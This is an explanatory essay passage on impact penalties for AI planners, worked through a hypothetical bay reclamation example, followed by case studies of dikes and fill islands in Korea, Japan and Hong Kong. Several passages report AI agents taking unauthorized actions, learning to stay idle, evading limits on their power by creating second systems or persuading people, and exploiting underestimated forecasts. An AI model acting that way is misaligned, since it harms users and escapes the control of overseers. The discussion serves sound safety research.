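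The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that counted the side effect and was hidden from the agent. This is a fair way to compare formulas, but a government can't choose a weight by building eight dikes in the same bay and comparing the results.

Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests with 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent could simulate the consequences of its actions. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test and the vase test. Turner and colleagues attributed the failures to its baseline and its focus on losses, and expected it to pass with their own choices for both. When they varied the number of auxiliary goals, five random ones were enough to prevent side effects. They found that an agent with a penalty weight above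 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the simulation and any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so finishing earned 1 point but incurred a penalty of more than 1.

In the future-tasks experiments, exact calculation was feasible only in small worlds. One set of worlds required the agent to collect coins with boxes in the way. With no penalty, the agent ruined the position of every box in both the two-box and three-box worlds. A reward for reversibility made no difference, since collecting a coin is irreversible. The exact future-tasks method ruined no boxes in the two-box world but ran out of memory in the three-box world. There, a version that estimated the values with a neural network ruined about one box per attempt.

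*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced much larger test worlds and described avoiding side effects as a large, unsolved problem. The worlds are based on the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Disturbing one pattern can set off changes across the grid. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used four tasks in which an agent earned points for making grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The side effect was damage to green patterns, which did not affect the agent's points. The researchers measured this damage by comparing the green cells with how they would have developed on their own.

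The experiments used only one auxiliary goal, which nobody designed. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the auxiliary goal. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Points for the task |
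|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make grey cells, with more green patterns nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green patterns better in two of the static tasks but earned fewer points. In the task where new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. That task is the most relevant to reclamation because a bay also changes by itself.

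These are good results for a goal unrelated to green patterns. But the method performed worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, although adding goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why. It was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, which the standard setting raised gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it learned to stay still.

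Most AI agents are now built on language models, and researchers have usually measured their side effects after training instead of penalizing them during it, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes. These agents still cause side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 leading models made 2,211 attempts at office tasks and took an action the user had not authorized in 15.2 percent of them, and in 12.8 percent of the attempts that achieved the user's goal. Some training methods now use penalties again, with the same risk that agents learn to do nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, ended every training run with a success rate of zero.

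### The bay example with a penalty

For the bay, a simple measure of deviation is the average share lost across the fishery, the water exchange and the shorebird feeding, compared with today. It is the attainable utility formula with three named goals, if what remains of each feature stands for how well that goal could still be met. The closed dike loses 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which averages 0.867. The dike with openings averages 0.4 and the island 0.133. Subtracting the weight times the average loss from the net benefit gives these scores:

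| Option | Average loss | Weight 30 | Weight 60 | Weight 100 | Weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed dike | 0.867 | **74** | 48 | 13 | −333 |
| Dike with wide openings | 0.4 | 68 | **56** | 40 | −120 |
| Offshore island | 0.133 | 56 | 52 | **47** | −7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The closed dike is worth 20 points more than the dike with openings, and its penalty before weighting is 0.467 higher, so the planner chooses it at any weight below 20 ÷ 0.467, or about 43. The planner chooses the dike with openings from there to 75 and the island from 75 to 450, and builds nothing above 450.

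These ranges depend on what is on the list. At a weight of 78, the island scores 49.6 and the dike with openings 48.8, so the planner picks the island. If nobody had thought to list the shorebirds, the averages would cover only the fishery and the water exchange, and the dike with openings would win by 52.7 to 52.2. The bay would then also lose more of its fishery and water exchange than with the island, even though both were on the list. Ordinary errors in predicted impacts could also erase a margin this small.

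An average doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A design that left the fishery and the water exchange untouched but destroyed 40 percent of the shorebird feeding would get the same penalty as the island, even if the shorebirds were the only thing in the bay that is rare elsewhere.

Lindner and colleagues point out that choosing a weight amounts to choosing a constraint. Any weight between 75 and 450 gives the same result in the bay as a rule that the average loss must not exceed 0.2. But some limits have no equivalent weight. Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth design with a net benefit of 65 and an average loss of 0.25. Under a limit of 0.3 it would be the best choice, since it beats the island by 5 points, but no weight would select it. Below 75 the dike with openings scores higher, above 75 the island does, and at exactly 75 both score 50 while the fourth design scores about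 46. A planner with a penalty can therefore miss a reasonable compromise that a planner with a fixed limit would choose.

Nobody knows the right weight for the penalty in advance. Turner and colleagues say that, loosely speaking, it expresses how wrong the designers think their stated objective might be, which is hard to turn into a number. The usual advice is to start with a very high weight and lower it until the system does something useful. Naiff and Goel (2023) object in *Low-impact agency* that this works only if the system moves smoothly from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective" as the weight falls. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight in steps can take the system straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

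The advice works for the bay because the island is on the list of designs. If the planner starts with a weight of 500 and lowers it in steps of 50, the first design it chooses to build is the island. If the only options were the closed dike and nothing, the planner would build nothing until the weight fell to about 115, and then it would build the closed dike. Whatever the penalty, the planner can only choose among the designs that its search has found, so an engineer may do more for the bay by adding a milder design than by adjusting the weight.

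### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change as the system works. At each decision, the system has a few possible actions, including a cautious default, *a*₀, such as doing nothing. Several overseers score every action. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a simple formula or anything else that produces a number. The penalty for action *a* is the total difference between its scores and the default's:

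Δ(*a*) = Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The score that overseer *i* gives to action *a* is *q*ᵢ(*a*). This is attainable utility preservation with overseers' scores in place of attainable values. The system takes the action with the highest value of its own score minus βₜ · Δ(*a*), where βₜ is the current weight. Somebody then observes the loss, ℓₜ, which runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm, and the weight changes accordingly:

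βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The target α is the average loss users are willing to accept, and η is the step size. With a target of 5 percent and a step of 0.1, a fully harmful decision raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel one fully harmful one, so the weight balances out when one decision in twenty is harmful.

Adding up these changes leads to a guarantee. If losses have run above the target, the weight must have risen by η times the excess. But the weight can't rise far beyond a safe weight, βₛ, at which the system always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default does no harm, so at that point the losses stop and the weight starts to fall. After *n* decisions, then:

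average loss ≤ α + ((βₛ − β₀)/η + 1) / *n*

The starting weight is β₀. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an opponent, and the second term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, an AI model chose among about five actions at each of 100 steps. Five weaker models acted as overseers, each checking for one concern, such as harm or honesty. A violation counted only if a less harmful action had been available. Over ten runs, the unconstrained model's violation rate was 21.5 percent. With a target of 10 percent, the rate fell to 10.9 percent, and the average reward in the game fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent and the reward was 39.5. Always taking the least harmful action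 earned 35. The rates were close to the targets, and users could see roughly how much reward they would give up for each one.

A government building a single dike gets almost nothing from this guarantee. Suppose that the weight starts at 0, the safe weight is 1, the step is 0.1 and the target is 5 percent. The bound on the average loss over *n* decisions is then 0.05 + 11/*n*. For one decision it is 11.05, although no loss can exceed 1. The bound stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until the twelfth decision, when it drops to 0.97. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 10 percent takes 220 decisions. The bay's figures, a safe weight of 450 and a step of 45, give the same bound because only the ratio of the safe weight to the step matters here. The planner makes its first decision at a weight of 0 and chooses the closed dike.

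Starting at the safe weight avoids that first mistake, but each harmless decision then lowers the weight until the planner does something harmful. The method needs losses to learn from and treats them as interchangeable, so 19 harmless projects and one that ruins a bay would exactly meet a 5 percent target.

Slow effects loosen the bound further. Overman and Bayati show that if losses become known up to *D* decisions late, the bound grows by *D*/*n*. A planner that makes one decision a month and learns about damage to a fishery ten years later has a *D* of 120. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound would not fall below 1 until the 138th decision, after eleven and a half years.

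Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany checks on individual actions. For irreversible actions, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) argues for limiting the probability that the system takes one at any point in its task, which is closer to what protecting a bay requires. The adjustable weight could still help with the many small decisions within a project, such as when to open a sluice or pause a dredger, if sensors report the harm within hours and no single mistake does lasting damage.

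### Objections and replies

Impact penalties are meant to spare designers from listing everything that matters. Turner and colleagues argue that choosing auxiliary goals doesn't require such a list, because the goals can be random. Breaking things makes most goals harder to achieve, so protecting the ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the goals people have. Their experiments support this for gridworlds and the Game of Life, where the designers had already decided what a state of the world consists of. For a project in a bay, deciding how to describe the state of the bay is most of the problem. Naiff and Goel give the example of a system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. Likewise, a measure based on tonnes of sediment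 moved would rank an ordinary storm above the loss of every shorebird in the bay.

People therefore have to tell the system which changes matter. Turner and colleagues expected a few task-related goals to be enough when a system can't observe everything. For reclamation, these might be catching fish, feeding birds and keeping the water clean. But designers can leave a goal out, as with the shorebirds at a weight of 78.

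A less obvious difficulty is that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the system itself could still do, rather than what the people affected could do. A planner that controls the sluices of a closed dike may have more control over the bay than before, even though the fishers have lost their living. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough system could make large changes and still keep its own options open. It could also get around a limit on its own power by creating a second system or persuading people to act for it. They consider measures of the world's features, such as the three columns in the bay example, less vulnerable to this.

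Letting a planner forecast its project's effects carries the same risk as letting it forecast its own baseline, and Naiff and Goel found little research on the problem. Even if someone else produces both forecasts, a planner that searches thousands of designs may find the ones whose harm the forecasts happen to underestimate.

The main practical obstacle in the early work was the amount of computation required. Relative reachability compares every state with every other state. A map of a bay with only 100 squares, each either land or water, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, and therefore about 10⁶⁰ pairs to compare. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a sample of representative states instead. Attainable utility preservation takes much less computation because it needs only one set of estimates per goal. In the Game of Life tests, each training run took about 8 hours on a graphics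 processor with the penalty and 6 without it. However, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes the existing measures as usable only in fairly simple environments, because they require the system to observe the full state of the world.

The penalty takes little computation when a planner compares complete designs on a short list of measured effects, as in the bay. It is a few lines of arithmetic, and nearly all the computation goes into the models that predict tides, sediment and fish. But the planner loses the general protection against unlisted harm that relative reachability was meant to provide.

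The objection most relevant to reclamation is that some tasks consist of a large impact. The purpose of the project is to turn sea into land, so a penalty on all change would penalize success. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, as with the omelette, but counting the intended change still distorts the choice among designs. Suppose the new land adds 0.2 to the loss of every design in the bay. The planner still switches from the closed dike to the dike with openings at a weight of 43, and to the island at 75, but it now stops building at 180 instead of 450. If the land adds more than about 0.67, no weight selects the island, which is the mildest design, and as the weight rises the planner goes from the closed dike to the dike with openings and then to building nothing.

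One solution is to penalize only the harm beyond what the task requires, much as Overman and Bayati counted a violation only when a less harmful action was available. In the bay, each design would be penalized only for its loss beyond the island's. The planner would still switch designs at weights of 43 and 75. But the island would carry no penalty, so no weight would lead the planner to build nothing. Somebody else would therefore have to decide whether the land is worth having.

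## Bays closed by dikes: what was foreseen and what happened

An impact penalty for closing a dike can be no more accurate than the forecast of what the dike will do. Such forecasts can be checked for three dikes in South Korea and Japan, closed in 1994, 1997 and 2006, because officials said beforehand what they expected and researchers later measured some of the results. The official predictions below all come from later accounts, some written by opponents of the projects, rather than from the original assessments.

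### Lake Shihwa

Shihwa lies about 40 kilometres southwest of Seoul, on a coast where the sea used to rise and fall by as much as 10.3 metres. In 1987 the government began building a 12.7-kilometre dike there to create farmland on the drained flats and a freshwater lake to irrigate it. The dike left 109 square kilometres of tidal flat permanently dry and enclosed a lake of 56.5 square kilometres.

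*Environmental and ecological effects of Lake Shihwa reclamation project in South Korea* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports that construction began a year before the environmental assessment did. According to this review, the assessment required that sewage works be ready, that their outflow go to the open sea, that other wastewater stay out of the lake, and that the operators have a plan for exchanging lake water with seawater. The government had not met these conditions when it finished the dike, and Lee and colleagues think the lake would have fared much better if it had. The assessors had therefore foreseen the main danger, but nothing prevented the government from closing the dike before the sewage works were finished.

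The planners also underestimated the amount of sewage. They expected about 300,000 people in the neighbouring cities, but by the mid-1990s there were more than 500,000, along with over 1,600 companies in one of the industrial estates. In 1995 about 314,000 cubic metres of untreated or poorly treated wastewater ran into the lake every day. The streams that feed the lake are short and bring in about 340 million cubic metres a year, roughly what the lake can hold. Even without an ecological model, the planners could have worked out that water could stay in the lake for 300 days once the sea was shut out.

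The usual measure of the lake's pollution is chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen it takes to break down the organic matter in a litre of water. It averaged 3.2 milligrams per litre in 1993, 5.9 in 1994 and 17.4 in 1997. In summer, fresh water lay on top of heavier salt water, and the oxygen ran out at depths of two to six metres. Some seabed species disappeared, and a few worm species that tolerate pollution became dominant near the dike.

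The government first opened the gates to the sea in 1996, ran tests in 1997 and let seawater in regularly from 1998. It gave up its plan to irrigate from the lake in 1998 and its plan for a freshwater lake in 2000, when oxygen demand was back down to 4.3. Several other measures, including diverting treated sewage to the open sea, began in the same years and could also have improved the water. But the lake got worse again in 2002, when less seawater came in, and Lee and colleagues conclude that seawater caused most of the improvement.

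Recovery then slowed almost to a halt. Between 2001 and 2011 oxygen demand fell only from 4.5 to 3.7, against a target of 2, although the government spent more than $556 million on sewage works after 2000. Pollution from pipes fell by more than half between 2003 and 2009. Over the same period, the pollution that rain washed off the land rose by 16 percent as factories and housing, some of them on land the dike had created, replaced fields and forest. Seabed life recovered in the middle of the lake and near the dike, but not at the inner end, where the streams come in.

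By the review's count, the government spent $1.546 billion on the lake's water, 2.7 times the $565.5 million that the dike cost. The total includes $248 million for a sewage works that opened in 1987, before the lake needed cleaning up, and about $430 million for a power station that produces electricity as well as improving the water. Without those two items it is about $870 million, or one and a half times the cost of the dike. Most of the remainder went on more sewage works, which two growing industrial cities would eventually have needed anyway. Even so, a planner that counted only the cost of the dike would have left out a large part of the total cost.

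The 254-megawatt tidal power station in the dike has been in full operation since 2012. It moves about 160 million cubic metres of seawater a day, nearly half of what the lake can hold, and was planned to exchange about 200 times as much water as the old sluices. The state water company expected it to make the lake about as clean as the sea outside, where oxygen demand is around 2. A government model predicted less improvement, with oxygen demand in the warm months falling from 5.58 to 3.30 in the middle and outer lake and changing little at the inner end. There, seawater reaching further up the lake could even strengthen the layering that uses up oxygen.

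Lee and colleagues wrote too soon after the opening to test either forecast. The government had meanwhile added a cap on pollution from the surrounding land. *Mitigation of COD and TP by Implementing Total Pollutant Load Management System* (Lee and Lee, 2019) describes the cap as a Korean version of an American rule, which sets the largest amount of a pollutant that a lake can take in and still meet a water-quality target. At Shihwa the target for the end of 2017 was an oxygen demand of 3.3, slightly worse than the level measured before the dike. Lake Shihwa is still saltwater and depends on the tide coming through the dike.

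### Saemangeum: the forecasts

When the pollution at Shihwa became national news, South Korea was building a much larger dike further south, at Saemangeum. The project began as a promise in the 1987 presidential election, and *The Saemangeum tidal flat* (Ryu, Nam and colleagues, 2014) dates its environmental assessment and economic evaluation to the same year. Construction started in 1991. The plan was the same as Shihwa's but on a larger scale. About 280 square kilometres of tidal flat would become farmland, and another 120 square kilometres would become a freshwater lake for irrigation. After a pause for an expert review and several lawsuits, the last gap in the 33-kilometre wall was closed in April 2006.

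Much of what is known about the official forecasts comes from *The 2006-2008 Saemangeum Shorebird Monitoring Program Report* (Moores, Rogers and colleagues, 2008), published by conservationists who wanted the tides restored. According to its foreword, by the marine ecologist Chul-hwan Koh, the government argued that the lake water would be fit for farming and that farmland would bring 3.4 times the benefit of the natural flat. It also predicted that new tidal flats would form outside the wall, although the wall runs through deep water.

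According to Koh, that ratio valued rice at six times the international price. If rice had been the only benefit, the international price would have reduced the ratio to about 0.57, making the flat worth more than the fields. This correction may be too large, because the calculation presumably included other benefits and South Korea has long kept its domestic rice price high. But the ratio clearly depended on a price that the government supported.

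The government also dropped farmland as the project's main purpose. In 2007, a year after the wall closed, it cut the share of the new land meant for farming from 100 to 72 percent, and in 2008 to about 30 percent, leaving the rest for industry and towns. Ryu and colleagues call this a failure of the original plan. A planner told in 1991 to deliver farmland at the lowest cost could have done so perfectly and still produced something its users no longer wanted, with the tidal flat already gone.

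Moores and colleagues quote a 2003 online statement in which the agriculture ministry said that snipes and plovers would "easily move their habitat" to other flats 5 to 20 kilometres away. It named Gomso Bay to the south and the Geum estuary to the north. At the time, the government also planned to reclaim much of the Geum estuary, and it dropped that plan only in 2006.

### Saemangeum: the birds

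Saemangeum was the most important known stopover for shorebirds on the Yellow Sea. The birds feed on its mudflats as they migrate between Australia or New Zealand and the Arctic. Every April and May from 2006 to 2008, Moores and colleagues organized repeated counts at Saemangeum and at the two places the ministry had named. The table gives the highest counts for the two larger sites. The great knot feeds mainly on small shellfish, while the dunlin is a less specialized shorebird.

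| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shorebirds, Saemangeum | 176,955 | 68,743 | 46,018 |
| All shorebirds, Geum estuary | 66,627 | 93,342 | 98,402 |
| Great knot, Saemangeum | 86,288 | 31,739 | 12,460 |
| Great knot, Geum estuary | 29,838 | 50,000 | 13,780 |
| Dunlin, Saemangeum | 62,508 | 31,074 | 25,992 |
| Dunlin, Geum estuary | 23,310 | 38,664 | 53,565 |

The ministry was roughly right about the dunlin. Most of those that left Saemangeum seem to have gone to the Geum estuary, and the total for the study area fell by only 7 percent. Great knots also seemed to be moving there in the first year, when their numbers in the estuary rose by two thirds. A follow-up study that ended in 2007 might have reported that the forecast was coming true. A year later the estuary had fewer great knots than before the wall closed, and their total across the study area had fallen by 77 percent.

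Across all species, Saemangeum lost about 131,000 birds, while the Geum estuary gained about 32,000 and Gomso Bay several thousand. A national survey in May 2008 found no sign that the remaining birds had settled elsewhere in South Korea. Fewer great knots reached Australia, and Moores and colleagues suspected that the project had reduced the species' world population by a fifth. That estimate is less certain than the counts because China was losing mudflats at the same time.

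The 2006 figures are too low to serve as a baseline. The unfinished wall had already weakened the tides by then, and some birds had probably left. *Effects of the Saemangeum Reclamation Project on migratory shorebird staging* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2017) compares counts from 2004 and 2005 with counts from 2011 to 2013. At Saemangeum, the number of shorebirds had fallen by about 95 percent during the northward migration and 97 percent during the southward one. In the Geum estuary, it had risen by 5 and 20 percent respectively. The bay example assumed that a closed dike would destroy 90 percent of the shorebird feeding, so the actual result was, if anything, slightly worse.

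The neighbouring Geum estuary couldn't replace Saemangeum, for reasons that could have been found on a chart. Its flats are small and narrow, and the highest tides cover them completely, leaving the birds nowhere to rest, as happened for days at a time in spring 2015. A barrage on the river had also turned sandy ground into mud, which suits fewer of the shellfish that great knots eat. Moores and colleagues add that fishers who had lost their living at Saemangeum came to the estuary to dig for shellfish, so they were competing for food with birds displaced by the same dike.

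Two species did increase, the bar-tailed godwit slightly and the endangered Far Eastern curlew a great deal. Lee, Chung and colleagues suspect that the extra curlews came from damaged sites in China and elsewhere. Anyone who looked only at the number of curlews would have credited the wall with a benefit it probably didn't cause.

A planner working from the ministry's forecast would have entered a loss of zero for shorebirds, so no penalty weight, however high, would have protected them.

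### Saemangeum: the water, the seabed and the fishery

Before the seawall was built, spring tides at Saemangeum had a range of about seven metres. After the closure, seawater could pass only through two sets of sluices with a combined length of 540 metres, and the range dropped to less than a metre on most tides. In 2007 it was often about 25 centimetres. Shellfish came to the surface of the drying mud and died in enormous numbers, which gave the birds a one-time surplus of food.

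In 2008 the operators left the sluices largely open, and the tidal range recovered to about 1.3 metres. But they closed the sluices during the lowest tides of April and May, apparently to control pollution. Mud that had always been under water then lay exposed for four or five days, and more of the animals in it died. Because the sluices affected both water quality and life on the flats, adjusting them for one could harm the other.

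Surveys found warning signs on the seabed a year or more before the last gap in the wall closed. Ryu and colleagues compared surveys from 1988 with others from 2003 to 2005, when more than 80 percent of the wall was standing. On the upper shore, far from the wall, the animals and microscopic algae had changed little. Lower down they had changed more, especially near a finished section, and opportunistic species had become more common. On one line across the flat, the number of algal species fell from 232 to 194, but specialists had renamed and reclassified some of them between the surveys, so the changes in the animals are clearer evidence.

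The area had supported about 20,000 people who lived from fishing and gathering shellfish, and their losses came quickly. Moores and colleagues report that about 90 percent of them lost their livelihood, and that of the 1,207 boats in use when the wall closed, fewer than 100 were still active in 2007. The government had expected some of this, since arguments about fair compensation for the fishery date back to at least 1997. Effects beyond the wall were less expected. Fishers in the Geum estuary blamed changed currents for silt on their flats, which is plausible but rests on their observations rather than measurements.

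The promise about farm water is harder to judge because the standard changed with the plan. South Korea grades lake water, with higher numbers for dirtier water. Oh, Jeong and Choi (2016), in *새만금 농업비점오염 저감에 의한 호 내 수질 변화 모의*, give the revised targets as grade 4 in the upper and middle lake, beside the farmland, and grade 3 in the lower lake, beside the towns and tourist areas. They also note that the tidal flat used to clean the water, so pollution from the two rivers matters more now that the flat is gone. The builders then had to pay for other ways to treat the water.

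Kim Jong-gu analysed the lake's water and found that it had deteriorated once the wall kept the sea out, and that meeting the target would take measures in the lake as well as upstream. Kim and Park's *상류제수문 방류조건에 따른 새만금호의 영향범위 예측* reports a simulation in which pollution exceeded the target at two points, one on each river's arm of the lake. In monthly surveys in 2021, chemical oxygen demand was around or above the grade 4 limit in both arms in summer and autumn, but total organic carbon stayed within grade 3. All of these results come from a lake that still received seawater through the sluices, whereas the official forecast was for a freshwater lake.

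Making the water at Saemangeum fresh would have brought back a problem seen at Shihwa. Oh and Choi (2017), in *새만금 담수화 관련 제염기간 평가*, estimated that the surface would lose its salt in about three years but that the deep water would take much longer. A fresh layer would then sit on a salty one, as it did at Shihwa when the oxygen ran out. Oh and Choi worked for the state rural corporation responsible for the project, and they published this forecast 11 years after the wall closed.

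### The 2026 plan for Saemangeum

On 28 October 2026 a government committee approved a new master plan for Saemangeum. *(상) 새만금 기본계획 변경…공공주도 매립으로 개발 '속도'* (Kim Yang-geun, 2026) reports that the plan moves the completion date from 2050 to 2035 and provides 37.5 square kilometres of industrial land. Private investors were supposed to fill the land, but many held back because they had to pay first and could not tell when they would get their money back. Now a public corporation will issue bonds and fill the land itself. Some areas will stay in reserve, with no fixed use until there is demand.

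The immediate reason for the change was the carmaker Hyundai's plan to invest 9 trillion won, according to Kim's second article, *(하)새만금 기본계획 변경…특구지정·기반시설 등 후속조치 속도* (2026). Hyundai wants to build an AI data centre, a robot factory cluster, solar farms and a hydrogen plant, and the old timetable was too slow. Few of these uses could have been in the 1987 evaluation. They may well be worth more than rice, but that would not support the original forecast, which was about farmland.

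The plan is also to include more sluices and tidal power, to prevent floods and improve the water. With these, the government would let more of the sea back in twenty years after the closure. Kim Ha-young (2026), in *한수원, 새만금 조력발전 공동개발 추진…농어촌공사·수자원공사와 협력*, reports that two days after the approval, three state companies agreed to develop a tidal power station at the wall together. One of the three is the water company that forecast clean water for Shihwa.

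Experience at Shihwa suggests that letting in more seawater will help most near the openings and least in the upper lake, where the rivers bring in the pollution. The comparison is imperfect because Saemangeum's rivers carry far more water, about 6.4 billion tonnes a year before the wall. More seawater could also revive some of the remaining flats if the operators allow a regular tide. In 2008 animals still lived in hundreds of hectares of these flats, and Moores and colleagues thought that regular tides would keep some birds coming. But the new plan also speeds up the filling, and tides cannot revive flats that have been buried under an industrial estate. Finishing 15 years earlier also leaves less time to see how well the new sluices work before the remaining land is committed.

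### Isahaya Bay

Isahaya Bay is an arm of the Ariake Sea, on the Japanese island of Kyushu. On 14 April 1997 the government closed it by dropping 293 steel plates into the last gap of a seven-kilometre dike. The dike was meant to create farmland and protect the low-lying land behind it from floods. It cut off about 35 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the area at Saemangeum.

The official assessment, completed in 1986, accepted the loss of the flats inside the dike and predicted that effects on the Ariake Sea outside would stay within acceptable limits. The reservoir behind the dike has persistently missed its water-quality target, but most of the dispute has been about the sea.

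In the winter of 2000 to 2001, the harvest of nori, the seaweed used to wrap sushi, collapsed in the Ariake Sea, one of Japan's main producing regions. A bloom of microscopic algae had used up the nutrients the seaweed needed, and fishers blamed the dike. Nori harvests recovered in the following years, although there have been bad seasons since. The pen shell, a large and valuable shellfish, did not recover. Its decline is harder to connect to the closure, because fishers in Isahaya Bay had to stop harvesting it in 1993, after construction began but four years before the gates shut.

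The fishers say the dike caused more algal blooms and lowered oxygen near the seabed by removing flats that had cleaned the water and by weakening the tidal currents that mixed it. Tides in the Ariake Sea have weakened, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the dike and how much to changes in the ocean outside. Other possible causes of the harm include warmer water, a barrage on the largest river and the acid that nori growers use to clean their nets. Catches of several species were also falling before 1997. A poor harvest four years after a closure and a recovery the next year are each weak evidence on their own.

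Opening the gates for long enough would help to settle the question. At Shihwa, the amount of seawater entering the lake varied from year to year, and pollution varied with it. In 2001, an expert committee appointed by Japan's agriculture ministry recommended a series of openings, the longest lasting several years. The ministry opened the gates for about four weeks in the spring of 2002 but did not go on to the longer trials, which could have shown whether the fishers were right. Farmers on the new land feared salt damage and flooding. Courts issued conflicting orders, and in 2023 a Supreme Court decision left the government free to keep the gates closed.

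### Foreseen, underestimated and missed

The table sorts the main effects by how well the official forecasts predicted them. "Missed" covers effects that officials expected not to happen and effects for which the later accounts mention no forecast.

| Bay | Foreseen | Foreseen but underestimated | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Shihwa | Sewage would pollute the lake unless treatment and diversion came first | The growth of the cities and the amount of wastewater | Lack of oxygen in deep water; loss of seabed life; pollution from building on the new land |
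| Saemangeum | Loss of the tidal flat; some loss of fishing inside the wall | Pollution of the lake and the difficulty of treating it | The fall in shorebirds; more shellfish digging in the Geum estuary; the switch from farmland to industry |
| Isahaya Bay | Loss of the flats inside the dike | Pollution of the reservoir; possibly the effect on tides and fisheries outside, where the cause is disputed | None that both sides accept |

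## Islands built of fill: what was foreseen and what happened

An island of fill is less likely to trap pollution the way the closed dikes at Shihwa and Saemangeum did. But its weight makes the ground beneath it sink, and it takes habitat from the animals that swim there. Two large airports, one in Japan and one in Hong Kong, show how well engineers and assessors predicted these effects.

### Kansai: the sinking

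Kansai International Airport occupies two artificial islands about five kilometres offshore in Osaka Bay, where the water is 18 to 20 metres deep. Its planners put it that far out to avoid the noise complaints and land disputes that had troubled older airports. According to *Settlement of the Kansai International Airport Islands* (2015), work began on the first island in 1987 and on the second in 1999, and their runways opened in 1994 and 2007. Each island covers a little over five square kilometres.

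The islands rest on clay, which consists of tiny grains with water between them. When builders pile fill on top, the water at first carries most of the extra weight, so its pressure rises and it seeps away. The grains then pack closer together and the ground sinks. In sand this is over almost at once, but water moves through clay so slowly that the sinking can go on for decades. Engineers estimate the time with a simple formula:

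*t* = *T* · *H*² / *c*

*H* is the farthest that water has to travel to get out of the clay, and *c* is a property of the clay that is higher when water escapes faster. *T* depends only on how much of the sinking is complete, and is about 0.85 when 90 percent is complete.

Halving the distance water must travel to leave the clay cuts the settling time to a quarter. The builders therefore put more than 2.2 million vertical columns of sand through the upper layer of clay, which is 17 to 24 metres thick, to drain it. Spread evenly over both islands, the columns would be about 2.2 metres apart. Most of the water then had to travel only about a metre sideways, instead of up to ten metres up or down. By the formula, the clay would settle 80 to 100 times faster, although the calculation for sideways flow is slightly different. Most of the upper clay's settling could then happen during construction,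 while it was still easy to add more fill.

The columns did not reach the older clay underneath, which is hundreds of metres thick. Furudoi and Kobayashi (2009), in *Geotechnical Issues and Approach on Kansai International Airport Project*, count predicting its settlement among the project's main difficulties. Engineers have to estimate how much weight the clay can bear before it starts to compress heavily, which depends on the loads it carried long ago. They also have to judge from scattered boreholes whether the beds of sand within the clay connect well enough to drain it. If 300 metres of clay compresses by one percentage point more than expected, the surface sinks an extra three metres. Builders then need more fill to keep the island above the sea, and the added weight compresses the clay further.

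The airport was originally forecast to sink 13 feet (about 4 metres) over 50 years, according to Airline Routes & Ground Services, a website that draws on a Smithsonian magazine article. The first island has sunk by an average of 13.66 metres since filling began and 3.84 metres since the airport opened, according to the operator's measurements reported in the South China Morning Post. About 9.8 metres of the sinking therefore came before the opening.

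How wrong the forecast was depends on when its 50 years began. If they began with the filling, the island has already sunk more than three times as far as predicted. If they began at the opening, the error is much smaller. The island has sunk almost the predicted 4 metres in the roughly 30 years since then, and at its latest rate of 6 centimetres a year it would exceed the forecast by about a quarter after 50 years. The website compares the forecast with sinking during construction, which suggests that the 50 years began with the filling.

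The second island is younger and is still sinking faster than the first. Its engineers could check their methods against 12 years of measurements from a neighbouring island on similar clay.

The airport has coped with the error and handled about 30.6 million passengers in 2024. Its engineers always expected the ground to sink, so they put the terminal's columns on jacks so staff could keep the building level. They were less prepared for flooding, which a typhoon caused on the first island in September 2018. In The Star's *Japan’s Kansai Airport sinking due to subsidence issues* (2025), a Professor Ishikawa says the designers had considered the effects of sinking but still made mistakes, such as putting emergency facilities in basements that could flood.

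### Hong Kong's third runway: the forecast

In 2014 Hong Kong's Airport Authority wanted to add 650 hectares of land for a third runway, next to an airport that already stood largely on fill. The site was in the range of Chinese white dolphins, which keep to shallow coastal water. They belong to a population of more than 2,000 in the Pearl River estuary, most of which lies outside Hong Kong. Only about 60 used Hong Kong's waters in 2012, and that number had been falling for a decade.

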